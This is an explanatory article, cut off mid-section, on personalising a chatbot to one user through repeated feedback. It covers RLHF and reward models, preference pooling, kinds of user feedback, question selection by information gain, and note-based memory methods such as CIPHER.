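# Personalising a general chatbot to one user through repeated feedback, and how this differs from fine-tuning

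## A general assistant, one user, and the places where feedback can be stored

A general chatbot is a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, which a developer has trained to give answers that suit people in general. Every user starts with the same default length, tone and layout. Personalising the chatbot means adapting its answers to one person. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to tailoring: a ready-made suit fits someone of average build well enough, but a bespoke one fits better. One way to personalise a chatbot is through repeated feedback. The user corrects, edits or rates an answer, or replies to a question about it, and the system uses that response in later answers.

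An editor who uses a chatbot every working day might want replies under 150 words, with British spelling and no bullet points, but full detail on medical questions. A new colleague would learn these preferences within a few days. A chatbot can learn them only if the system stores the editor's corrections in a form that affects later answers. The system can store them in several quite different places.

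### Weights, context and training from preferences

In ordinary use, a language model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the model's internal numbers, usually billions of them, which are set during training and then stay fixed. The context is all the text the model receives before it answers: the developer's instructions, any stored notes or retrieved passages, and the conversation so far. From these the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. When the editor types "no bullet points", those words join the context and make bullets less likely for the rest of the conversation. The weights don't change, so a new conversation starts without any trace of the request.

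Developers set the weights in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which mainly continues the text it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, replies in two sentences with the name and the dates of office. These later stages are called fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's weights or weights added to it. Developers usually begin with examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on people's preferences between answers.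 Lambert notes that RLHF is now one of several components of fine-tuning, alongside training on problems with checkable solutions, but it still does much to shape style.

RLHF needs a way to turn human choices into a number. Labellers see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, typically a language model that developers have altered to output a single score r, then learns to predict those picks. The standard link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry formula:

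P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being picked. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training makes the labellers' picks as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across all the comparisons. The chatbot then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the chatbot moves from the starting model.

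The function r has no term for the person who made the choice. All labellers' comparisons are pooled to produce a single score.

### What pooling does to the individual

Suppose 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones, and the chatbot does not know which kind of user it has. If it gives a short answer with probability p, the share of satisfied users is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. This share reaches its maximum of 60% when p is 1 and the chatbot always answers briefly. More training data cannot raise that maximum, but a chatbot that knew each user's preference could satisfy everyone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) uses the same 60/40 split for direct and carefully qualified answers, and adds that a user can be in the minority on several traits at once. If length, layout and spelling each divide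 users 60 to 40, independently of one another, the style that follows the majority on all three suits only about 22% of users completely.

Reward maximisation pushes a chatbot towards the majority style. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a case where 51% of people prefer one answer, 49% prefer another, and the reward model represents this split perfectly. The majority's answer earns a slightly higher score, so a chatbot trained purely to maximise the score gives that answer every time. They call this extreme case preference collapse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference training, repeats the result and notes that it disproportionately harms groups with little representation in the data.

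The penalty for straying from the starting model softens this, though often not by much. In the 60/40 case, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the short answer a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Standard RLHF multiplies the starting model's odds of a short answer by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives both lengths equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model gives short answers about 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that makes the chatbot's answers match the proportions of the preferences, and in their experiments it brought two small models 29% and 41% closer to that target. Matching proportions is sensible if the concern is that minority views disappear, but it doesn't tailor answers to the individual user. A chatbot that gives short answers at random 60% of the time satisfies 52% of users (0.6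 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always follows the majority satisfies 60%.

*Personalization and pluralistic alignment of LLMs via reinforcement learning fine-tuning*, a 2025 talk by Jaques, warns of another outcome, where averaging serves all users poorly. A medium-length compromise would have that effect here, but whether pooling feedback produces such a compromise depends on the case. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, 2023) reports a proof that standard preference learning combines the views of differing labellers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it wins its comparisons. If everyone ranks the medium answer second, the short answer wins 60% of its comparisons, the medium 50% and the long 40%. In this example, pooling therefore favours the short answer preferred by the majority and poorly serves the minority who want long answers.

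Pooled training may not even maximise average satisfaction. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the single reward model as the utility function of a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. But comparisons carry little information about how strongly people feel. Suppose the 60% who prefer short answers each get half a unit of satisfaction from a short answer and none from a long one, while the other 40% each get a full unit from a long answer and none from a short one. Long answers then give the higher average, 0.40 against 0.30. If people choose fairly consistently, short answers still win about 60% of the comparisons and get the higher score. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user supplies only one comparison, every training method loses some average satisfaction in the worst case, and RLHF can lose far more than the best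 alternative. Typical losses may be much smaller. They also point out that the comparisons carry no user labels, so a developer cannot sort the users into groups afterwards.

Real people's preferences seem to differ widely. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two earlier projects, even with trained labellers. The labellers behind a model are also few. Kirk and colleagues put the usual number at fewer than 100, and Gârbacea, two years later, put it at a few thousand. When ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "a single default can't capture every preference". This evidence counts against settling matters of taste by pooling feedback, but not against common standards where people agree or where the issue is accuracy or safety.

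The editor has reason to complain about the defaults. Lambert describes how preference-trained models drift towards longer, heavily formatted answers with bulleted lists. Before preference training, one Tülu 3 model explained RLHF in four plain paragraphs; afterwards it used numbered points under bold headings. Clicking the thumbs-down button on such an answer may not help the editor much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal for training one model shared by everybody. The editor's click would have changed that model's defaults very slightly for all users, including those who like bullets.

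### The feedback cycle

Personalisation makes the score depend on the user again. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes the score as r(x, y, u), the satisfaction that user u gets from answer y to request x. Its goal is to find, for each user, the way of answering that makes this score highest on average. But no system can look up the editor's r. It has only what it kept from past feedback, which we call the user state, s, whatever form it takes.

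Per-user calibration is then a repeated cycle. The user sends a request x. The system draws an answer y from the distribution

p(y | x, s)

The user responds with feedback f, and the system computes a new user state with some update rule U:

s' = U(s, x, y, f)

At the next request, s' replaces s. (In statistics, "calibration" usually has a different meaning, which is making stated confidence match actual accuracy.) The formula does not specify what U is. It might be a language model that writes a sentence into a file, or a round of training. It might also leave s unchanged, as it should when the feedback is only "thank you".

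Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built a system on this pattern for shopping and household-robot tasks. It keeps a written memory for each user, asks before acting when an instruction is ambiguous and the memory holds nothing relevant, and revises the memory when the user objects to what it did. They formally distinguish the user's true preferences, which the system cannot observe, from the memory, which is only an estimate of them. When the estimate is incomplete, the system can detect the gap and ask, but when the estimate is wrong, nothing triggers a question and the system acts on the error as if it were correct.

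The feedback cycle has to continue even after the system appears to have learned the user's preferences, because those preferences can change. Liang and colleagues prove that when preferences change from time to time, a system that never takes feedback after acting makes mistakes in proportion to the number of tasks, while one that corrects itself at the first error after each change makes only about one mistake per change. The proof assumes that the system records each correction properly and that the user's objection reveals the right action, though real corrections are often vaguer.

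U has to infer how widely each piece of feedback applies, as the editor's first week shows. On Monday the editor asks for a summary of a contract, gets 400 words in bullets, and replies, "Under 150 words, please, and no bullets." U must apply this request to this summary, all summaries or everything, and s is still empty, so there is no earlier feedback to guide the choice. Suppose U applies it to everything. On Wednesday the editor asks how two medicines interact, gets a 120-word answer, and objects that detail matters on a medical question. U now has to add an exception without discarding the rule. Liang and colleagues use a similar case, in which a user who has asked for Coke turns out to prefer tea when sleepy. Because one person's preferences vary with the situation, averaging over a user's own requests can repeat on a small scale the mistake of averaging over the public.

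### Where the user state can be kept

The user state can be stored in the current conversation, where Monday's correction stays in the context as an earlier message but has no effect once the editor starts a new chat. It can be stored as user notes, which products often call memory. These are readable text, such as "under 150 words, except on medical questions", that the system adds to the context of later conversations. It can be a preference model, a separate function that predicts how much the editor will like an answer, so that the system can generate several and pick the best. It can be a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) to shift its answers, for instance towards plain prose. Or it can be stored in the weights by fine-tuning on the editor's feedback, which changes either the model itself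 or only an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed.

The same information about a person can be stored in more than one of these places. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, took 152 profiles from a nationally representative survey, each describing how much priority a person gives to values such as security or achievement. For each request, they selected the relevant values and applied them by prompting, steering activations or training an adapter. Methods that targeted the relevant values did better than no personalisation or putting the whole profile in the prompt, so the choice of what to apply mattered as well as the place. Nobody corrected an answer and no profile changed, so the study covers p(y | x, s) but has no counterpart to U.

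Where feedback is stored doesn't determine how the system learns from it, so "calibration" could refer to either. If it means keeping information outside an unchanged model, in notes for example, then calibration is an alternative to fine-tuning, and comparing the two means comparing context with weights. If it means the repeated cycle of feedback and adjustment, then a system that retrained the editor's adapter every Friday on that week's corrections would be calibrating and fine-tuning at the same time. Everyday cases don't show which meaning is right. The editor might type all the rules into a settings box on the first day and never correct anything again, and the assistant would fit without any cycle. An employer might save up a year of the editor's changes and train on them once, again without a cycle.

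## Collecting feedback that says what the user wants

An update rule can use only the feedback it receives, and some kinds of feedback reveal far more than others. If the editor gets a 400-word contract summary in bullets, they could rewrite it, say what is wrong, click thumbs-down, pick the better of two versions, ask again in different words, or answer a question from the assistant. After a thumbs-down, the assistant has to guess whether the length, the layout or the legal content was at fault. Rewriting the summary leaves much less to guess but takes the editor several minutes.

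| Feedback | Effort for the user | Information carried | Usual misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a draft | High, though often work the user would do anyway | The fault and its repair | Taking a fact about one document for a lasting preference |
| Correction in words | A sentence or two | The fault, often the repair | Applying it too widely or too narrowly |
| Rating | One click | Overall approval or disapproval | Blaming or crediting the wrong feature |
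| Choice between two answers | Reading both answers | Which is better, at most one bit | Assuming that the winner is good |
| Follow-up message | Nothing extra | Sometimes a fault, often nothing | Taking a new request for a complaint, or silence for approval |
| Answer to a question | An interruption and a short reply | Whatever the question covered | Turning a reply about one case into a rule |

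### Ratings and choices

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a rating as a value a person gives to a single item, and comparative feedback as a judgement of one item relative to another. Both carry little information. A bit is the information in the reply to a yes/no question when both replies are equally likely. A choice between two answers has only two outcomes, so it carries at most one bit, and less if the system could have predicted it. When the system is 95% sure that the editor will pick the shorter answer, the pick carries about 0.29 bits on average. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also carries at most one bit. A score from 1 to 10 could carry up to 3.3 bits, but only if the user gave every score equally often.

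Neither kind of feedback includes a reason. If the editor prefers 120 words of prose in British English to 400 words of bullet points in American English, the assistant can't tell which of the three differences mattered. It can learn more from a single choice by offering two versions that differ only in layout.

Ratings and comparisons are useful at different stages. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, study how to find the best few items in a large pool, such as job applicants, with a limited number of human judgements. Thumbs ratings quickly show roughly how good an item is, but they don't distinguish close contenders well. Comparisons do, but using them early wastes effort on pairs of weak items. Goldberger and Rudi therefore favour ratings early and comparisons later, and their method for deciding which to use beat the few existing alternatives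 in simulation. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) also identifies a simple setting in which mixing the two gives more accurate results than either alone for the same budget. These arguments apply only partly to chatbots, because Goldberger and Rudi give each item one fixed quality, whereas a short answer may suit a question about a contract but not a medical one.

People also judge answers differently when they see them side by side. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores that annotators gave to single answers with scores they gave to pairs. The two sets were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons, apparently because the annotators focused on different qualities in each case. A system that treats ratings of single answers as choices between answers may therefore infer preferences the user never had.

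### Edits and corrections in words

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out that users of writing and coding assistants often fix unsatisfactory answers themselves. Their edits therefore accumulate without anyone asking for them. If a user changes "color" to "colour", the edit shows both what was wrong and how to fix it, and methods such as CIPHER can infer a written description of the user's preference from the change. But users often edit for several reasons at once, and some of the new text may rely on facts that the assistant never had.

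In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined notes from 30,000 real patient visits, which an AI product had drafted and clinicians had edited. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs did not support, such as the addition of a recent test result. They then fine-tuned three small models on hospital summaries with simulated edits. The models covered more of what clinicians would write but made more unsupported statements. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Removing the unsupported edits before training kept much of the gain in coverage and largely prevented the loss of accuracy.

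Jeong and colleagues split each edit into the smallest changes that serve a single intention. They then classify each change by whether it alters clinical content, whether the inputs support it, and whether it would suit clinicians generally or only this one. The last judgement was the hardest. All three experts agreed on only 16 of 25 changes, and the automatic classifier matched the experts on 13. Jeong and colleagues discard personal changes in their strictest filter because they want a better model for everyone. The editor's assistant needs those changes, and it can tolerate some confusion between personal and general ones, since a change that would suit everyone usually suits the editor too. Confusing a preference with a fact does more harm. For example, a client's name that the editor inserted on Monday should not appear in Tuesday's summary.

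Describing what is wrong with a response takes less work than fixing it, but more time than clicking to give a preference. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of preference training, reports that labellers took about three times as long to give feedback in words as to state a preference.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much the extra detail in feedback helps a model repair an answer. They had a language model plant one error, such as a reversed condition in code, in each of a set of good answers and write feedback at three levels of detail. The same model and a smaller one then tried to repair the answers.

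| Feedback given | Repaired by the larger model | Repaired by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "There is a problem" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Both models improved about three times as much when feedback explained how to fix the error as when it only stated that something was wrong. These errors had objectively correct fixes, many of which a capable model can find unaided. It cannot work out alone that the editor dislikes bullets, so explicit feedback probably matters more for taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also looked at feedback from real conversations, and an AI classifier labelled only 47.9% of it as applicable to every user who asks the same question. Other feedback was specific to one user, as when someone asked for a pasta recipe and then added that it should be vegan. Such feedback can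 guide that user's assistant well, but it is a poor basis for changing a shared model.

When a user corrects a chatbot in words, the usual mistake is to apply the correction too narrowly or too broadly. In *Guardian Angels*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2025) complains that chatbots make the smallest possible fix without considering what the correction implies. For example, if the editor says "no bullets" because they want prose, an assistant might remove the bullet marks but leave disconnected fragments. The opposite error is to treat a remark about one summary as a rule for every answer.

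### Words against scores in training

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models repair single answers. Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering*, asked whether training on written feedback also improves a model more than training on scores. They used a benchmark in which each question comes with the asker's earlier questions, a fuller account of what the asker wanted to know, and a checklist of points a good answer for that person should cover.

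In their method, VAC, one model answers the question and a second model criticises the answer. The critic is given the asker's fuller account, which the answering model never gets. The answering model revises its answer using the criticism, and fine-tuning then trains it to produce the revised answer directly. The critic writes 16 criticisms of each answer and is trained on the one that led to the revision with the highest checklist score. Salemi and Zamani ran three rounds of this. For comparison, they trained the same model on scores alone. It wrote 16 answers to each question and was trained on the one that scored highest on the checklist.

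On a scale from 0 to 1, VAC averaged 0.469 across three subject areas, compared with 0.442 for training on scores and 0.416 for the model without personalisation. The 6% gain over training on scores came mostly from questions about lifestyle and personal development. On arts and entertainment, training on scores did slightly better, at 0.358 against 0.345. Human raters also compared answers to 100 questions from VAC and the strongest of the other methods, which plans an answer before writing it. They preferred VAC on 44% and the other method on 23%, and rated the rest as ties.

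This is good evidence that criticism in words can be a better training signal than a score, though Salemi and Zamani tested only one answering model, with 7 billion parameters. The criticism came from a well-informed model rather than from users. In one comment on an answer about turkey stock, it recommended specific signs that the stock was done, a clearer structure and cooking times for different bones. A busy user is more likely to type "too long", so the advantage may be smaller with real users.

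### Mining follow-up messages

Users who never click a rating button may still react in their next message. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 26.5% retried an earlier request with feedback, nearly 5% retried one without feedback, and only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were retries with feedback.

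Jin and colleagues turn these messages into preference pairs. If a user replies "Could you provide more details?", for example, a model rewrites the earlier answer to meet the request, and the rewrite is paired with the original and marked as preferred. A model also condenses each user's past conversations into a short description. Training makes the chatbot more likely to produce the rewrite than the original when that description is in its context. For requests that drew no feedback, the chatbot generates 64 answers, and a reward model that also reads the description picks the best and the worst as a pair.

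Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against ChatGPT's original answers from 38.2% to 62.5%, with an AI judging which answers suited the user better. Human participants preferred the trained model to the starting model in 72.6% of comparisons. Most of the gain depended on filtering out bad pairs, such as those where the rewrite scored lower than the original. With filtering, the gains were 23.4 points on the user-based tests and 17.7 on standard benchmarks, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without it. However, filtering carries a risk for personalisation, because Jin and colleagues count feedback that conflicts with common expectations as noise, and a user with unusual tastes will often give such feedback.

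In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to find the feedback in fully labelled conversations. It missed nearly two-thirds of the feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models should do better. Praise was also sometimes misleading, since users in one of the two collections studied often praised a chatbot for complying with a harmful request.

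Liu and colleagues also trained models on answers that a stronger model had rewritten to address users' complaints. Compared with training on fresh answers from the same stronger model, this improved results on short questions in three of four cases but worsened them on longer, more complex questions in all four. They suggest that detailed requests leave little intent unstated, so a model that has learned to infer it may follow the instructions less closely.

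Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the conclusion that such feedback is a poor signal, and blame the AI judges that researchers use to measure improvement. They selected real conversations in which a large model had resolved the user's complaint only when it could read the feedback. The judge preferred the answer that resolved the complaint in only 34% of these cases. However, their check for whether a complaint had been resolved agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations, and they did not retrain Liu and colleagues' models, so the dispute remains open. Still, an AI judge's verdict is weak evidence that feedback has failed to help a particular user.

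Since praise is so rare, it is hard to tell from silence whether the user is satisfied. The editor may have stopped replying because the summary was perfect, or because it was quicker to write one by hand.

### Finding the wrong assumption after a rejection

When a user rejects an answer, the assistant learns that something it has stored about the user may be wrong, but not which part. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) illustrates this with a flight search. The assistant asks what departure time would work, and the user replies, "Not before 6 p.m." The assistant stores this as a wish to leave before 6 p.m., which rules out the flight the user wants. The user will refuse every flight it proposes, and a refusal looks the same whether the mistake concerns the time, the price or the number of stops.

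Their method, LOCI, considers each flight the user might want and works out which stored assumptions would have to be wrong if that were the right one. Flights that fit more of the assumptions generally get a higher probability. The probability that an assumption is wrong is then the total probability of the flights it excludes:

P(assumption i is wrong) = Σ b(x), summed over every flight x that assumption i excludes

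Here b(x) is the probability that the user wants flight x, given the stored assumptions and the refusal. Suppose the assistant has stored "before 6 p.m.", "direct" and "under £200", and the user has refused the only flight that meets all three. Of the other flights, three fail only "before 6 p.m.", one fails only "direct", and none fails only "under £200". If exactly one assumption is wrong, and the flights and assumptions were otherwise equally plausible, the wrong assumption is "before 6 p.m." with probability 3/4 and "direct" with probability 1/4.

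LOCI then acts on the assumption most likely to be wrong. It deletes the assumption if the probability of error is high, asks the user to confirm it if the probability is moderate, and otherwise carries on. Deleting requires no effort from the user at first, but it may discard a true assumption, which the assistant then has to ask about again.

Morosini and colleagues tested this in guessing games like Twenty Questions, using a language model instructed to reply as a user with a set target would. After a wrong guess, LOCI needed 46–79% fewer further turns than the best alternative in each of four subject areas. Starting over took about 42 turns on average, compared with 8 for LOCI. The model that had made the mistakes was also worse than LOCI at finding them.

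LOCI needs a finite list of possible targets, but no list contains every summary the editor might accept. It also assumes that the user's target stays fixed, so it would treat a change of mind as an earlier misunderstanding. The assistant can still choose whether to keep, check or delete each of its notes about the user. If the editor rejects a 140-word prose summary, the assistant should keep the well-supported notes on length and layout, and check the assumption with the least evidence.

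### Choosing which question to ask

Gwern also observes that most chatbots don't ask their users questions. One way to choose a question is by expected information gain, which Morosini and colleagues use as one of their question-asking strategies. The assistant lists the possibilities, gives each a probability p, and measures its uncertainty as H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. The value of a question is the expected fall in H:

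gain = H before the reply − average H after the reply

Monday's correction, "Under 150 words, please, and no bullets", leaves the assistant unsure how far the length limit extends. Suppose it assigns these probabilities:

| What the limit covers | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only this contract | 10% |
| All summaries | 40% |
| Every answer | 30% |
| Every answer except medical ones | 20% |

The chatbot's uncertainty about which answers the editor's length limit covers is 1.85 bits. "Did you mean only this contract?" would probably get a no, and would remove 0.47 bits of that uncertainty on average. "Should medical answers be this short too?" would remove 0.88 bits. "Should I also keep ordinary explanations short?" is the best of the three because it is equally likely to get a yes or a no, and so would remove a full bit. If the editor says yes, the chance that the limit covers every answer rises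 to 60%, the chance of a medical exception rises to 40%, and the medical question would then remove 0.97 bits. An open question, "When should I keep to this limit?", could resolve all 1.85 bits, but the editor would have to think harder and type more.

Information gain doesn't measure the consequences of a poor answer. An overlong explanation wastes a minute of the editor's time, while a medical answer that omits a drug interaction could do harm. The assistant might therefore ask about medical answers first, even though that question would yield slightly fewer bits of information. A question isn't worth asking if no reply would change what the assistant writes.

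For a new user, the starting probabilities have to come from other people. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so a reply about one is also evidence about the other. The system matched users' true preferences 80.8% of the time, against 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning, and needed 2.5 to over 15 times fewer interactions. Its guesses about preferences it never asked about will be least reliable for people with unusual combinations of preferences.

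*(CPER) From Guessing to Asking* (Baskar, Verelakar and colleagues, 2025) estimates uncertainty without listing the possibilities. Its system generates several answers to the same message and treats large differences between them as a sign of uncertainty. It combines this with a measure of how well the message fits the information it already has about the user, and uses the result to guide its questions. For example, when a user mentions liking science fiction with strong world-building, it asks whether the technology or the society appeals more. Human evaluators comparing five systems chose its replies about films 54% of the time, though they often disagreed with one another. Comparing answers can miss uncertainty about a default that they all share. If all the sampled summaries use bullets, the assistant will appear certain about layout even though it has no information about the editor's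 preference.

### An order of collection for a new user

These results come from separate tasks, so the order below is a reasonable inference and has not been tested. In the first session, the assistant can ask one open question about what the editor always or never wants, then one or two short questions on points where users differ and a mistake would matter. With a long questionnaire, the editor would have to predict preferences that real drafts will soon reveal.

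During the first week, the assistant should learn mainly from the user's edits and corrections. After a correction, it can fix the draft at once and ask how widely the correction applies only if the user's reply would affect later answers. It should separate changes of style from new facts before storing anything. A thumbs-down is most useful as a cue to ask "What was wrong with it?", since the click alone doesn't identify the fault.

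The assistant can wait until it has the main preferences before asking the editor to choose between two answers. These choices are useful for qualities that the editor recognises but can't easily describe, such as how formal a letter should sound, as long as the two answers differ only in that quality. Follow-up messages can provide evidence at any stage, but an ambiguous one should change the user state only if the pattern recurs or the editor confirms it. If the editor rejects an answer that followed every stored preference, the assistant should check the most doubtful preference before deleting any.

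## Turning corrections into written notes the assistant reads

### Adapting within one conversation

Within a single conversation, the assistant does not need separate notes because the user's earlier messages are still in its context. It still has to infer what the user wants, including wishes the user never states. In *Aligning LLMs with Individual Preferences via Interaction*, Wu, Fung and colleagues (2024) trained four small chatbots to do this better and built a test for it, ALOE. Their training changes weights that all users share, while what the chatbot infers about one person stays in that person's conversation.

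The training conversations started from 3,310 imaginary users, each with a profile (such as an artist in Los Angeles with a daughter) and a personality. One language model played the user for up to ten rounds. In each round, a second model listed the parts of the user's profile and personality that the messages had revealed so far. A third wrote a reply tailored to that list, and a fourth replied without it. The chatbots first learned to imitate the tailored replies and then to favour them over the untailored ones. The tailored replies drew only on what the user had already revealed, so the chatbots learned to use clues that would also be available in a real conversation.

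In the test, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, simulated 100 new users for ten rounds each and rated every reply from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the user.

| Chatbot | First reply, before and after training | Tenth reply, before and after | Average of all ten, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 2.87, 4.05 | 4.70, 4.98 | 3.81, 4.76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.38, 4.06 | 3.46, 4.29 | 3.42, 4.18 |
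| Mistral 7B | 3.40, 3.85 | 3.68, 4.60 | 3.51, 4.21 |
| OLMo 7B | 2.55, 4.23 | 2.82, 4.88 | 2.89, 4.65 |

The average rating rose by 32% across the four chatbots, but this overstates how much they learned about each user. Training raised the rating of the first reply by 1.00 point on average and that of the tenth by 1.02. The chatbot has little to adapt to in a first message beyond a few clues, such as emojis or a chatty tone, so much of the gain seems to come from a style that is more appealing from the start. Mistral gives the best evidence of learning during the conversation. After training, its rating rose by 0.75 over the ten rounds, compared with 0.28 before.

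Later projects have the same aim. Jin and colleagues trained on follow-up messages from real ChatGPT users instead of invented ones, and Liang and colleagues gave their assistant a written memory that lasts beyond the task. The written memory matters more to the editor, because a chatbot trained as in ALOE has to work out the editor's dislike of bullets again in every chat.

### From an edit to a note

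Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, carry corrections from one task to the next as short descriptions in words. They chose text partly because retraining a model for every user would be expensive. Their framework, PRELUDE, treats each ordinary use of a writing assistant as one round of learning. In round t the assistant receives a request xₜ, guesses the user's preference in words, fₜ, and writes a draft yₜ that follows the guess. The user edits the draft into yₜ′. The cost of the round is the edit distance between the two versions, the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other:

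total cost = Σ edit distance(yₜ, yₜ′), summed over all rounds

If an assistant learns the user's preferences, this total should grow more slowly over successive rounds. Their algorithm for this is called CIPHER.

1. A small language model converts the new request into a vector, a list of numbers. Requests with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions.
2. CIPHER compares this vector with those of past requests and retrieves the notes attached to the k closest ones. Gao and colleagues tried k = 1 and k = 5.
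3. If k is more than 1, the main language model merges the retrieved notes into a single description.
4. The model writes a draft, with an instruction in its context to follow that description.
5. The user edits the draft, or leaves it alone.
6. If the edit distance exceeds a set threshold, the model compares the two versions and writes down a preference that would explain the changes. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the description it has just used.
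7. CIPHER stores the resulting note with the vector of the request.

The comparison in step 2 uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors a and b:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Step 6 has a threshold because the user may barely edit a draft that already followed the notes well. If the model had to explain those few edits, it would infer that the user has no preference.

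In the notation of the feedback cycle, the user state s is a list of notes, and the update rule U adds one note per round without rewriting or deleting old ones. CIPHER can therefore store "short" for contracts and "detailed" for medical questions as separate notes. Neither note needs to mention an exception, provided that step 2 retrieves the right one.

### How CIPHER did with a simulated user

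Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER in 2024, with GPT-4 as both the assistant and the simulated user. The assistant summarised 200 documents of five kinds and, in a second task, wrote 200 emails from notes of four kinds. The simulated user had a different preference for each kind, such as brief bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. The assistant was not told which kind of document it had. The simulated user first judged whether a draft met the preference and edited it only if it did not, because without this check GPT-4 edited every draft.

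The table divides the total edit distance by the 200 rounds.

| What the assistant used | Tokens edited per summary | Tokens edited per email |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from past rounds | 241 | 156 |
| One general preference, inferred from all past edits | 290 | 134 |
| Five similar past drafts with their edits | 193 | 162 |
| CIPHER, merging five notes | 165 | 50 |
| The user's true preference | 33 | 9 |

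CIPHER cut the editing of summaries by nearly a third. For emails, its best version, which used a different model to produce the vectors, cut editing by 73%, to 42 tokens. But an assistant that knew the true preference would have needed far fewer corrections. On summaries, CIPHER achieved only 37% of the possible reduction.

The single general preference did worse on summaries than no learning. Gao and colleagues suggest that it pushed the model firmly towards one style, which then took more work to undo when a document needed another. The editor's assistant runs the same risk if it turns Monday's remark about a contract into a rule for everything. Short notes also had an advantage over long examples, because past drafts and edits took up so much of the context. With those examples, the assistant processed about 800,000 tokens over the 200 summaries, compared with 300,000 with CIPHER and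 150,000 with no learning.

Some notes became accurate only slowly. After 12 rounds, the note for a film review specified clear, concise writing, and by round 123 it specified the questions and answers the user wanted. Others never became accurate. For abstracts of scientific papers, the user wanted something like a tweet, with emojis. Notes from rounds 20, 111 and 193 all included the emojis but also specified bullet points, which the user wanted only for Wikipedia pages. The retrieval step had probably mixed in notes from another kind of document.

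The share of drafts that needed no editing rose only a little over the 200 rounds, so part of the saving came from smaller edits to the other drafts.

In the first of two small follow-up tests with people, seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred CIPHER's to those based on past edits in 73.3% of cases. In the second, three others edited 20 drafts and left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those that used the true preference. The researchers told these three which preferences to enforce, so the study didn't test whether CIPHER could infer a person's own preferences. Today's models should write better notes than GPT-4 did, but they are less likely to have removed the harm from using a single general preference, which arose because the user wanted different things for different documents.

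### Adding failed drafts and the reasons they failed

CIPHER learns only when the user edits something. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025) starts from texts the user has already written, so the assistant can practise by itself. The method copies a three-stage form of fine-tuning. In that fine-tuning, a model first trains on a small set of the user's texts. It then writes its own versions, which count as worse than the user's. Finally, it trains on the pairs to move away from its own habits and towards the user's.

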